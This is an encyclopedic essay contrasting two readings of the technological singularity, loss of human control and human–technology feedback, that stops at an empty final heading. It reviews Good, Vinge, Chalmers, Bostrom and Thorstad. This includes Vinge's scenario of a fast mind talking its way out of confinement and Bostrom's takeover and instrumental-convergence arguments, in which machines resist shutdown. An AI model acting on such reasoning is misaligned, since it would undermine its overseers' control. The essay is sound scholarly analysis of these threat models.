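# The technological singularity as loss of human control or as feedback between people and technology

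## What the word singularity means and why it has two readings

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period in which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs cannot continue as before. Most discussions since the 1980s have focused on artificial intelligence (AI), though the idea is older and does not strictly require AI. The term has two rather different readings. In the loss-of-control reading, the singularity is a future event after which people no longer control the direction of technology. In the feedback reading, it is a process already under way in which technology changes how people live, the changed people make new technology, and the cycle speeds up without a clear moment of arrival. Supporters of either reading can trace it to the same sentence, which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958.

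### Ulam's sentence

*John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) is an obituary of Ulam's friend, who did founding work in game theory and computing and died in February 1957. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". He wrote that these appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

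Ulam gave no date, and he mentioned neither intelligent machines nor control. A reader who expects a break in history will emphasize the end of his sentence, where human affairs stop being what they were. The start of the sentence is close to the feedback reading, because it has technology and the way people live approaching the singularity together. The preceding sentence also gives that reading some weak support, because von Neumann worries there about people rather than machines. He fears that "the interests of humanity may change" and that people may stop caring about abstract science.

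Later writers have treated the sentence as more authoritative than it is. It is Ulam's summary of a conversation, without quotation marks, whereas the line about humanity's interests is a direct quotation. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter from a futurist book, presents the sentence as von Neumann's own words and argues for taking them seriously because he knew so much history. Ulam was more guarded. He praised von Neumann's forecasts of the Second World War, but added that the calamity von Neumann expected almost immediately afterwards never came. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) describes von Neumann as forecasting the singularity's arrival, which omits Ulam's hedge about appearances. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that Ulam wrote his draft in haste in December 1957 and asked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer what to leave out or add. The draft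 already contained the sentence in its final wording, hedge included, and Oppenheimer answered that he would not change a word of the article.

### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The function 1/x has one at zero, because division by zero has no result, and its size grows without limit as x approaches zero. Mathematicians call this kind of singularity a pole. At an essential singularity, the function approaches neither a single value nor infinity. The usual example is e^(1/z) near zero, where z is a complex number. As z approaches zero from the positive side, the value grows without limit; from the negative side, it shrinks to zero; and along the imaginary axis, it circles without settling. In any neighbourhood of zero, however small, the function comes as close as one likes to every complex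 number.

Ulam may have meant "essential" in this strict sense, or only as "fundamental". There is some evidence that he had the mathematics in mind. On the next page of the obituary, he describes von Neumann's way of forecasting events from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique by which mathematicians extend a function beyond the region where they first knew it. An essential singularity is a point to which that technique cannot extend the function. If Ulam intended the connection, he was describing a point where extrapolation from history fails, regardless of how fast things change there. This inference is weak because it rests on two phrases a page apart.

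Physicists use the word "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where density and the curvature of space-time become infinite in theory. Nothing that crosses the surrounding event horizon, including light, can get back out, so nobody outside can see what happens within. Eden traces the technological term to this image rather than to mathematics. That origin seems doubtful for Ulam but fits the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge much better. Vinge popularised the word, and in a 1983 essay that Transpolitica quotes, he compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole".

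In the loss-of-control reading, the undefined value stands for rules that stop applying, and the event horizon stands for a point of no return. The feedback reading needs only the ever-steeper curve from the mathematics. It can also use a horizon, but an ordinary one, which moves back as the traveller moves forward. Vinge discussed this alternative in 1998 on an email list, as part of a debate on his idea that the economist Robin Hanson had organised (Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly see a horizon, and he granted that this metaphor "implies that change is ongoing". He still kept the word "singularity". He expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human being, and he doubted that one could speak of the same person persisting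 through it.

These borrowings have limits. Elias, in an essay against the term, points out that scientists discard models for many reasons, such as finding a simpler one that generalises better, and that a singularity is a much stronger condition than the failure of a model. The singular point is also a property of the formula, which may have no value for a certain year even though the world will be in some state that year. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, warns that critics make the opposite mistake when they assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and then dismiss the whole idea as unphysical.

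### Exponential, hyperbolic and asymptotic

Much of the disagreement depends on what kind of curve "accelerating" refers to. Suppose that some quantity X, say the level of technology, feeds its own growth. Sandberg discusses a rule for this that economists have applied to knowledge:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X′ is the rate of increase, g is a positive constant, and the exponent φ sets how strongly the current level of X speeds up its further increase. If φ is 1, growth is exponential, so the doubling time is constant and X is finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic in the broad sense. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and the formula gives an infinite value for X at a definite date. If φ is less than 1, X still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

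In the table, both kinds of growth start at a level of 1 and first double after ten years. The hyperbolic case uses φ = 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and X equals 20/(20 − t) after t years.

| Level reached | Exponential growth: years from start | Hyperbolic growth: years from start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 18.75 |
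| 1,024 | 100 | 19.98 |
| Infinity | Never | 20 |

Exponential and hyperbolic growth are hard to tell apart for the first ten years, although only hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponent φ does not have to be as large as 2 for this to happen. With φ = 1.1, each doubling takes only about 7 per cent less time than the last, but if the first takes ten years, the formula still reaches infinity after roughly 150 years. Heinz von Foerster's equation for world population is a well-known example of hyperbolic growth.

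An asymptote is a line that a curve approaches without reaching. In the hyperbolic case the line is vertical and stands at year 20. A horizontal asymptote marks a ceiling. Logistic growth, for example, looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a maximum, as knowledge might if there were only a finite number of useful facts to discover. People often use "asymptotic" loosely, for something that keeps getting nearer but never arrives. That fits a ceiling but is misleading for a vertical asymptote, because year 20 will arrive, and before then growth must stop following the formula. Someone who says that humanity is approaching the singularity asymptotically may therefore mean that it has a date or that it will never come. "Exponential" is also used loosely. Vinge wrote in 1993 of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", in a passage that Elias quotes, but an exponential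 curve on its own has no point at which it runs away.

### Nine meanings and three schools

Sandberg collected nine meanings of "technological singularity" from the literature: accelerating change; technology that improves itself; an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems make still smarter ones; the emergence of superintelligence, meaning minds far more capable than human ones; a prediction horizon, beyond which present knowledge cannot forecast; a phase transition to new forms of organisation; a crisis brought on by growing complexity; the inflexion point at which growth begins to slow; and infinite progress in finite time, which he thinks few if any people find plausible. He sees three main groups among them, which match three schools described earlier by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one in each. The core claim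 of the Accelerating Change school is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The core claim of the Event Horizon school is that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind, and its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school is that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement then triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, up to superintelligence. Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI,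 contradicts the strong claims of both the Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion schools.

The loss-of-control reading draws on the intelligence explosion, superintelligence and usually the prediction horizon. The feedback reading draws on accelerating change, self-improving technology and, in some versions, the phase transition. Neither reading requires infinite progress. The readings match the lists imperfectly, because neither author treats loss of control as a separate category. People infer it as a consequence of superintelligence, and it has since become part of the definition. The encyclopedia entry from which Elias starts describes growth that "accelerates beyond human control". Mutual change between people and technology is also nearly absent from the lists, although Sandberg links social change to the first of his meanings.

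### The two readings and where they part

On the loss-of-control reading, people will eventually build machines that are better than they are at research, including research on machines. Those machines will design their own successors, in a series of improvements that the British statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. The change will be quick by historical standards; Transpolitica gives a decade as the upper limit. Afterwards, people will no longer decide how technology develops, and their earlier forecasts will be of little use.

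In the feedback reading, people make tools, the tools change how people work, learn and organise themselves, and these changes lead people to make the next tools sooner. This process does not require anything to take control from people. Elias draws arrows in both directions between individuals, society and technology, but the arrows differ in strength because most people affect society less than society affects them. The technology writer Kevin Kelly and the systems theorist Francis Heylighen have developed similar accounts at greater length.

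The two readings differ on three questions. The first is whether the feedback leads to a particular date, as hyperbolic growth would, or only gets faster. The second is whether the feedback will continue to need people or could carry on without them. The third is whether people, if they lose control of technology, lose it suddenly or gradually, or whether they never had it. The answer to one question does not determine the others. A process might lead to a particular date and still need people, and people might remain necessary to it but have little say in its direction.

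The readings also differ in whether they describe an event or a process, an outside force or a mutual change, the future or the present. Sandberg also distinguishes local change, in which one system or small group pulls ahead, from global change, and fast change from slow. Authors combine these freely. A contributor to *what are the differences between a singularity*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff. Vinge's position was looser than his reputation suggests. In another message from the 1998 debate, he reduced the singularity to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress qualitatively harder to understand than those of the past. Neither claim concerns a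 vertical curve or who is in control.

Eden argued that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This definition suits the loss-of-control reading but fits the feedback reading poorly unless a discontinuity can last for decades, which Eden allows. He counts the physicist Eric Chaisson among the critics of the singularity because Chaisson, though he accepts both acceleration and superintelligence, sees no reason to rank the coming step above earlier ones in cosmic evolution. On the feedback reading, Chaisson would be close to a supporter. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is harder to classify. In July 2026 he said that "we are now in the singularity", but he also described the transition as part of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

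## The singularity as a force that escapes human control

The worry behind the loss-of-control reading is older than Ulam's sentence. In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing remarked that a thinking machine might think better than people, and he asked where that would leave them. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the passage, in which Turing imagined keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" but thought that people would feel humbled even then. Later writers gave reasons to doubt that people could or would turn off the power.

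### Good's argument and its proviso

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the argument that most later versions depend on. It takes up only a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a paper that many later writers date to 1965. The argument has the following steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
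2. People will probably build such a machine. (Good thought it more likely than not before the year 2000.)
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
5. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

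Step 5 does not follow from the definition alone, because a machine could beat every human designer and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that the step does follow if people designed the first such machine. That machine is within the reach of human designers, but because it is better at design than they are, it can produce something beyond their reach, and therefore something better than itself. This shows that at least one improvement is possible, but it might be small. Most of the later dispute is about how large the improvements would be and how long they would continue.

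The proviso in step 6 is the only part of the passage about control, and some quotations omit it. Chalmers ends his quotation just before it, while Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* prints it in full. The proviso is strange because people would rely on the machine's own advice to control it. Good does not seem to have regarded the machine mainly as a threat, since he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. His steps support an explosion of intelligence, but whether people lose control depends on whether the machine is docile, and the passage gives no argument about that.

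### Vinge's runaway

Vinge thought that Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large networks might wake up together with their users; people might be linked to computers so closely that they count as superhumanly intelligent; or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and its steady progress was Vinge's main reason for expecting superhuman intelligence within about thirty years. He distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he took to be about normal progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge expected only a glut of technology that nobody would properly absorb.

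Vinge argued from evolution that the change would be fast. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection can work, and natural selection has to test each variation in the world. People can run "what if" simulations in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Minds that ran these simulations at much higher speeds would differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals. To people, the change would look like a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Vinge also wrote that an intelligent machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

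Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman devices and study their results safely. Vinge thought this impractical even in the mildest case, a mind like a human one that merely runs faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked up at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a prisoner could spend ten years devising "helpful advice" that would secure its release while about five minutes passed for the masters. However, this calculation leaves out any time the prisoner must spend waiting to see how the masters react, which they do at their own pace.

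Vinge expected built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, to fail for a different reason. Any rule strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the unrestricted machine. He thought competition would also defeat prohibition, because every advance in automation brings so much economic, military and even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought people would have some influence at the beginning, like someone starting an avalanche who can choose where to push but may not know which push is right.

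### Prediction, steering and stopping

When people say that technology will escape human control, they may mean any of three things: that nobody will be able to predict it, steer it, or stop it. These failures can occur separately. A chess player who cannot predict a program's next move can still unplug the computer, and a town may know when a flood will arrive but be unable to stop it.

The claim that people could not predict events rests on the intelligence being superhuman. If people could work out everything that a mind would do, that mind would not be much more capable than they are. Vinge came to this idea as a novelist and reported that writers who tried to extrapolate carefully from technology felt "an opaque wall across the future".

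The claim that people could not steer events depends on a difference in aims as well as a large gap in ability. The gap does not matter much if the more capable party wants what the less capable one wants, and Vinge himself could imagine a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities. The comparison with rabbits assumes both conditions, and the argument about confinement is meant to show that people could not use force to make up for the difference in aims. Good's proviso is relevant because a docile machine would let people steer.

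The claim that people could not stop the process rests on competition, a premise about people that would apply equally to a technology with no intelligence. Of the three premises, only this one applies to the period before superhuman machines exist, when people could still switch everything off.

Vinge argued for all three, but strict unpredictability is hard to reconcile with his advice about the avalanche. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related objection in the 1998 debate that Hanson organised. Bostrom wrote that if knowledge of the world after the singularity were impossible, nobody would have a reason to try to bring the singularity about in a desirable way, because nobody could foresee the results of present actions.

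### Why the process might be irresistible

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," even if every government were in deadly fear of it. In the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky went further, claiming that no deliberate human action could prevent the singularity unless humanity died out first.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave a classic form to the idea of technology as a force with its own momentum in *The Technological Society* (1954). By "technique" he meant the whole body of efficient methods, in administration as well as engineering. Once a society compares methods by efficiency alone, he argued, it hardly chooses among them, because the most efficient method wins automatically and the problems it creates call for more technique. The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). In his account, people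 build large systems without foreseeing the consequences, and then adjust their own aims to what the systems need to run. This can happen without machines having wills of their own.

Ellul's account leaves it unclear why a society could not decide to value something above efficiency. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed an answer he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies can refuse a technology, but when it gives a large military or economic advantage, those that refuse it tend to lose ground to those that adopt it, or adopt it themselves to keep up. Over time, most of the societies that remain influential are adopters. This can happen even if all of them would have preferred a world without the technology. Dafoe did not think this made all technical change inevitable. Choice is easier to see in the history of a particular invention,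 while competitive pressure shows up at larger scales.

How fast such selection works depends on the size of the advantage. If adopters start with a tenth of the world economy and grow by 3 per cent a year while refusers grow by 1 per cent, adopters will hold only about 44 per cent of the economy after a century and about 85 per cent after two. A technology becomes irresistible within a few decades only if its advantage is much larger, or if refusers give in because they fear conquest or see their rivals getting richer. Vinge assumed a much larger advantage, which is plausible for machines that can do most intellectual work, but did not try to measure it.

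Using competition to explain a loss of control also has a more basic problem. Competition favours technology that helps whoever adopts it, and a machine that its owner cannot control may not help the owner at all. A government that expected such a machine to overthrow it would have no reason to hurry to build it. The best reply is that the advantage and the danger come at different times. Each improvement along the way is useful to its owner, nobody knows which one will lead to a loss of control, and a competitor who stops early bears all the disadvantages of stopping. This reply depends on uncertainty, so it would be considerably weaker if competitors had reliable evidence about which step was dangerous and a way to check that their rivals were also stopping.

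Belief in inevitability may also help bring the outcome about. Sandberg, quoted by another contributor to the 1998 debate, warned that talk of destiny makes many people feel helpless before something all-powerful. People who think restraint is futile are less likely to try it, and their rivals then have less reason to hold back.

### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's argument to show what an opponent has to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion, each of which applies only if no disaster or deliberate choice stops the work. Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters.

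1. People will create AI within centuries.
2. Within decades of the first AI, AI+ will follow.
3. Within decades of the first AI+, AI++ will follow.
4. So AI++ will arrive within centuries, loosely understood.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) concluded that nobody now alive would see AI++ unless medicine greatly extended human life. Prinz treated Chalmers's time limits as forecasts, but Chalmers had chosen them to be conservative. In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half.

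Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on whether the first AI comes from a method that is easy to extend. Machine learning is such a method, because a better learning algorithm should give a better result. Biological reproduction produces human-level minds, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Emulating a brain more accurately would not make it more intelligent either, although Chalmers expects emulations to help in the search for methods that do extend.

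Good's argument depends on its third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th improvement takes the series past a hundred times its starting level. Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail, with a 10 per cent increase leading to only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The improvements would then never stop, but together they would add only about 21 per cent, so a self-improving machine might never become much better than its designers. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for a certain class of systems and for enough generations to reach AI++.

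Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He avoids defining a defeater as whatever would prevent a singularity, since that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. Falling returns to research, for example, are not a defeater, because they limit the capacity itself and so would make a premise false.

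This version therefore leaves open whether people could stop the process. If governments banned the research and enforced the ban, superintelligence would not appear and the argument would still be sound. Chalmers says that considerations about artificial intelligence alone cannot rule out such outcomes, and he keeps the condition in his reply to critics, Chalmers (2012). The conclusion that the singularity is unstoppable also requires Vinge's premise about competition or something like Dafoe's mechanism.

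To meet the objection that intelligence is not a single measurable thing, Chalmers restates the argument with two capacities. The first can increase itself, as programming ability might if better programmers build still better ones. The second is a capacity that people care about, such as doing science, being happy or taking over the world, and it explodes only if it rises along with the first. An explosion in programming ability would therefore threaten human control only if it also brought an ability to gain power over people. Chalmers treats such connections as substantive questions that each need their own evidence.

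### Bostrom's argument from speed to power

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tried to supply that connection. According to the Oxford Martin School's (2014) summary of the book, the fate of many animal species now depends more on people than on the animals themselves, and humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. People have the advantage of making the first move, but the value of that advantage depends on how quickly the machine improves once it can help design itself.

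Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines Bostrom's growth model in detail. Bostrom calls the quality-weighted design effort that goes into a system optimization power, and the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence recalcitrance. The rate of improvement is the first divided by the second:

I′ = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. Suppose that recalcitrance falls as the system improves, so that R = 1/I, and that human effort alone would double I every eighteen months. Suppose also that the system adds effort in proportion to its intelligence, and that its contribution initially equals that of the people. The equation becomes I′ = kI(1 + I), with k set by the eighteen-month doubling. In this equation, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months and becomes infinite at eighteen months. Thorstad attributes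 these figures to Bostrom's model.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance. If R stays constant, the same combination of human and machine effort gives only exponential growth. If R rises in proportion to I, improvement eventually becomes nearly linear, even though the machine works on its own design throughout.

Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it happens within minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it takes months or years, and he argues that a takeoff is highly likely to be one or the other. Speed determines whether competitors can catch up. If a takeoff lasts a month and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If it lasts twenty years, a six-month lead matters little, and governments have time to respond. Bostrom infers that a quick takeoff would probably give a single project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning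 a lead large enough to dominate the world. The machine could then form what he calls a singleton, an arrangement with one decision-maker at the top.

Two further theses are about the machine's aims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue many of the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. If both are true, people cannot assume that the machine will be docile in Good's sense. Even a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might resist its operators, and after a quick takeoff it would have the power to succeed.

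In the 1998 debate, before Bostrom wrote the book, Sandberg questioned whether a technological lead would bring world domination. He pointed out that the United States had the first nuclear weapons but could not keep others from developing them. To dominate the world, the owner of a technology would need to detect every competing project, be far enough ahead to prevent it, and be willing to do so despite the risk of desperate counterattacks. Sandberg also expected superintelligence to emerge from a field with many earlier prototypes and competing groups. Bostrom's best answer is that a fast takeoff would give rivals less time than the four years the Soviet Union had to build its own bomb. This answer depends mostly on the growth model.

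### Objections to the growth claims

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a pattern engineers call Moore's law, but the productivity of the research behind it also fell, by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Hanson had made a similar argument in his contribution to the 1998 debate. He wrote that computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the design tasks got harder as well.

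Thorstad uses the chip figures against Bostrom. Bostrom justified falling recalcitrance by supposing that systems double in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. But the effort was far from constant, so the record suggests that recalcitrance has been rising. This seems to me the most damaging of Thorstad's points, because without falling recalcitrance the model does not reach an infinite value at any date.

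It does not refute Good's argument, though. Chip density kept growing exponentially for more than forty years despite the falling yield, because the industry increased its research effort fast enough to compensate. Thorstad replies that nobody can keep adding money and people at that rate. In Good's scenario, however, the research produces researchers, so the effort would grow with the results. Whether it would grow fast enough depends on how steeply the yield falls, which economists call the returns to research and can try to measure.

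Bottlenecks are another difficulty. Following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the rest does not speed up, the whole process is only ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and large amounts of energy, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. One answer is that a tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of research into a year, which might let a project leave its rivals behind. This answer works better for software than for hardware, because improving a program does not speed up the construction of the power station it will use. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but doubts that human brains are anywhere near them.

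Thorstad also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and that few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

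This evidence depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had already conceded that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. The two sides cannot settle whether intelligence is growing exponentially until they agree on a unit for measuring it. For the question of control, it might be better to ask how large an advantage in ability one party needs to prevail over another, which neither Thorstad's survey nor Chalmers's premises establish.

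Thorstad also finds the positive evidence for sustained growth very weak. Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Their design abilities differed by a relatively small amount, but Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer. Chalmers can avoid the second objection by referring only to design ability instead of intelligence, as his restated argument allows. He has no comparable answer to the first, because one early success is weak evidence about the fiftieth generation of machines.

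Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance include larger datasets, better hardware, improvements to emulated brains and a single decisive insight in software. Thorstad thinks the first three could plausibly bring some progress but sees no reason to think they would last through an explosion. He thinks the appeal to a decisive insight merely restates the hope. He concludes that growth through several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

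Defenders of the loss-of-control reading can best respond by making a weaker claim. Thorstad allows that falling research productivity may not matter much for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people know. People might lose control to machines that are only moderately more capable, especially if there were many of them. But as Thorstad points out, defenders would then have to show how machines without overwhelming superiority could take power by ordinary means such as hacking, money and social influence, while people and rival systems had time to resist. His critique is strong against a takeoff lasting months but much weaker against Chalmers's version, which allows decades for each step and needs only a limited series of improvements.

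### Objections about knowledge and power

Several contributors to the 1998 debate doubted that superhuman minds would be as far beyond human understanding as Vinge supposed. Vinge had compared people in that future to goldfish. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people have general language and reasoning and have already learned a lot about possible minds. Finney (1998) argued that even ants can predict some aspects of human behaviour. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that predicting something means giving some futures a higher probability than others, which physical laws already allow people to do. For example, a superintelligence probably cannot send signals faster than light, whatever it wants.

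Vinge's 1993 essay contains an answer to Hanson's objection. A dog's mind running at very high speed would probably not arrive at a single human insight in a thousand years, so minds differ in more than speed. Hanson could reply that the dog lacks exactly the general abilities that people have. But even if he is right, the predictions people could still make may be of little practical use. A chess player facing a much stronger opponent can predict who will win without knowing which move to guard against. So the objectors seem right that the future would not be completely unpredictable, but this does little to restore people's ability to steer it.

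At the end of the debate, Hanson complained that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman intelligence would come and how quickly change would follow. Hanson himself suggested, in the last draft of a later essay, that the economy might go through a change as dramatic as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The published version used stronger wording, which he called a bit too bold. He disagreed with Vinge about the mechanism of change and about whether anyone could analyse the result.

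Nielsen also questioned whether intelligence leads to dominance at all. He observed that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that very intelligent machines might not want to rule people or might occupy a niche where the two hardly compete. The instrumental convergence thesis is the natural reply, because a machine with no interest in ruling anyone may still want the energy and materials people depend on. That reply holds only if the machine pursues its goals over long periods and without much limit, which is an assumption about its motives rather than its intelligence.

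The philosopher Max More accepted that superintelligence might come suddenly but expected its effects to be gradual. A superintelligence would need money, experiments, and the cooperation of companies and people who work at their own pace, so More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". This is a good argument against a takeover within days, but it is less reassuring over a longer period, because a machine that needs cooperation can often get it by being useful. People might then give up control in stages and for sensible reasons, which later writers call gradual disempowerment.

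## The singularity as people and technology changing each other

The superintelligence that More imagined would have to work through people and companies, at least at first. Supporters of the feedback reading think that technology has always depended on people in this way, and people on technology. They see the singularity as a late stage in a very old cycle. This view appeals mainly because it doesn't depend on a machine that has yet to be built. Its supporters can look for every step of the cycle in the history of farming, electricity and computing.

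### The cycle

In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) describe the cycle as one in which people form a model of their surroundings, use it to change those surroundings, and then need a better model. Their main example is farming. A little knowledge of plants and animals let people settle and control their food supply. The growing settlements then brought problems that hunters had rarely faced, such as storing goods, managing waste and trading with strangers. People solved these by specialising and learning more, and the new knowledge let the settlements grow further.

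In general terms, the cycle has four steps.

1. A new tool changes the surroundings in which people live and work.
2. People adapt. They learn skills, drop old habits and set up institutions, and they may also become more numerous.
3. The adapted people want things that their grandparents had no use for, and some of them know how to build those things.
4. They build a new tool, which changes the surroundings again.

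The cycle speeds up only if adapting to a technology leaves people better at inventing. This is plausible for farming, since larger populations contain more inventors, and for writing, since literate societies lose fewer discoveries, but it need not happen with every technology.

A simple pair of equations shows why the human half of the cycle matters so much. Let T be the level of technology and H the capacity of people to use and improve it, and let each grow in proportion to the other:

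T′ = aH

H′ = bT

Both quantities then settle into exponential growth at the rate √(ab). If a and b are each 7 per cent a year, T and H double about every ten years. If technology becomes four times as responsive, raising a to 28 per cent, the growth rate only doubles and the doubling time falls to about five years. If people stop adapting altogether, b is zero, and technology grows by the same amount each year instead of the same proportion. Real tools and people are far messier than this, but the equations show how the slower side can limit the growth of both.

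### Electricity as a worked example

The electrification of the United States is an example of people and technology changing each other. The economic historian Paul David told much of the story in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. Electricity had still hardly changed most people's surroundings by the end of the century, when only about 3 per cent of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories.

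Factory owners were slow to adapt to electricity because they had built their factories around steam. A single large engine turned overhead shafts, belts carried the power down to the machines, and owners crowded the machines around the shafts in buildings several storeys high. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which brought only modest savings. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, build on one floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Engineers and managers had to learn how to design such factories, and few owners wanted to scrap buildings that still worked. Electric motors did not supply half of factory power until about 1920, and manufacturing productivity began to grow much faster only in the 1920s.

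Institutions and habits changed too. State governments set up commissions to regulate power companies' prices, and households reorganised their evenings and housework. It is less clear whether electricity changed the size of the population. Some economists have argued that appliances helped cause the baby boom by lightening housework, but the Amish, who did without most appliances, also had one.

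People with electricity at home wanted things to plug in, so they bought irons, washing machines and, from the 1920s, radios. To supply the radio market, manufacturers produced huge numbers of vacuum tubes, glass devices that switch and amplify electric currents. In 1945, engineers completed ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, using about 18,000 of these tubes. So a consumer market that electricity created helped supply the parts for the next major tool, the computer.

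The next cycles came faster in the home. Electric light took about forty years from Edison's power station to reach half of American homes. Radio took little more than ten years from the first regular broadcasts in 1920, and television took less than ten after the Second World War. Televisions could use existing wiring, and their buyers were already used to appliances.

It is not clear that workplaces adapted to computers any faster than to electricity. Companies could buy computers from the early 1950s, but American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s, a delay about as long as the one for electricity. Counting from the first microprocessor in 1971, the delay was about 25 years. The evidence for acceleration is therefore good for devices that people only had to buy and plug in, but doubtful for technologies that required them to reorganise their work.

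### Engelbart's plan to speed up the human half

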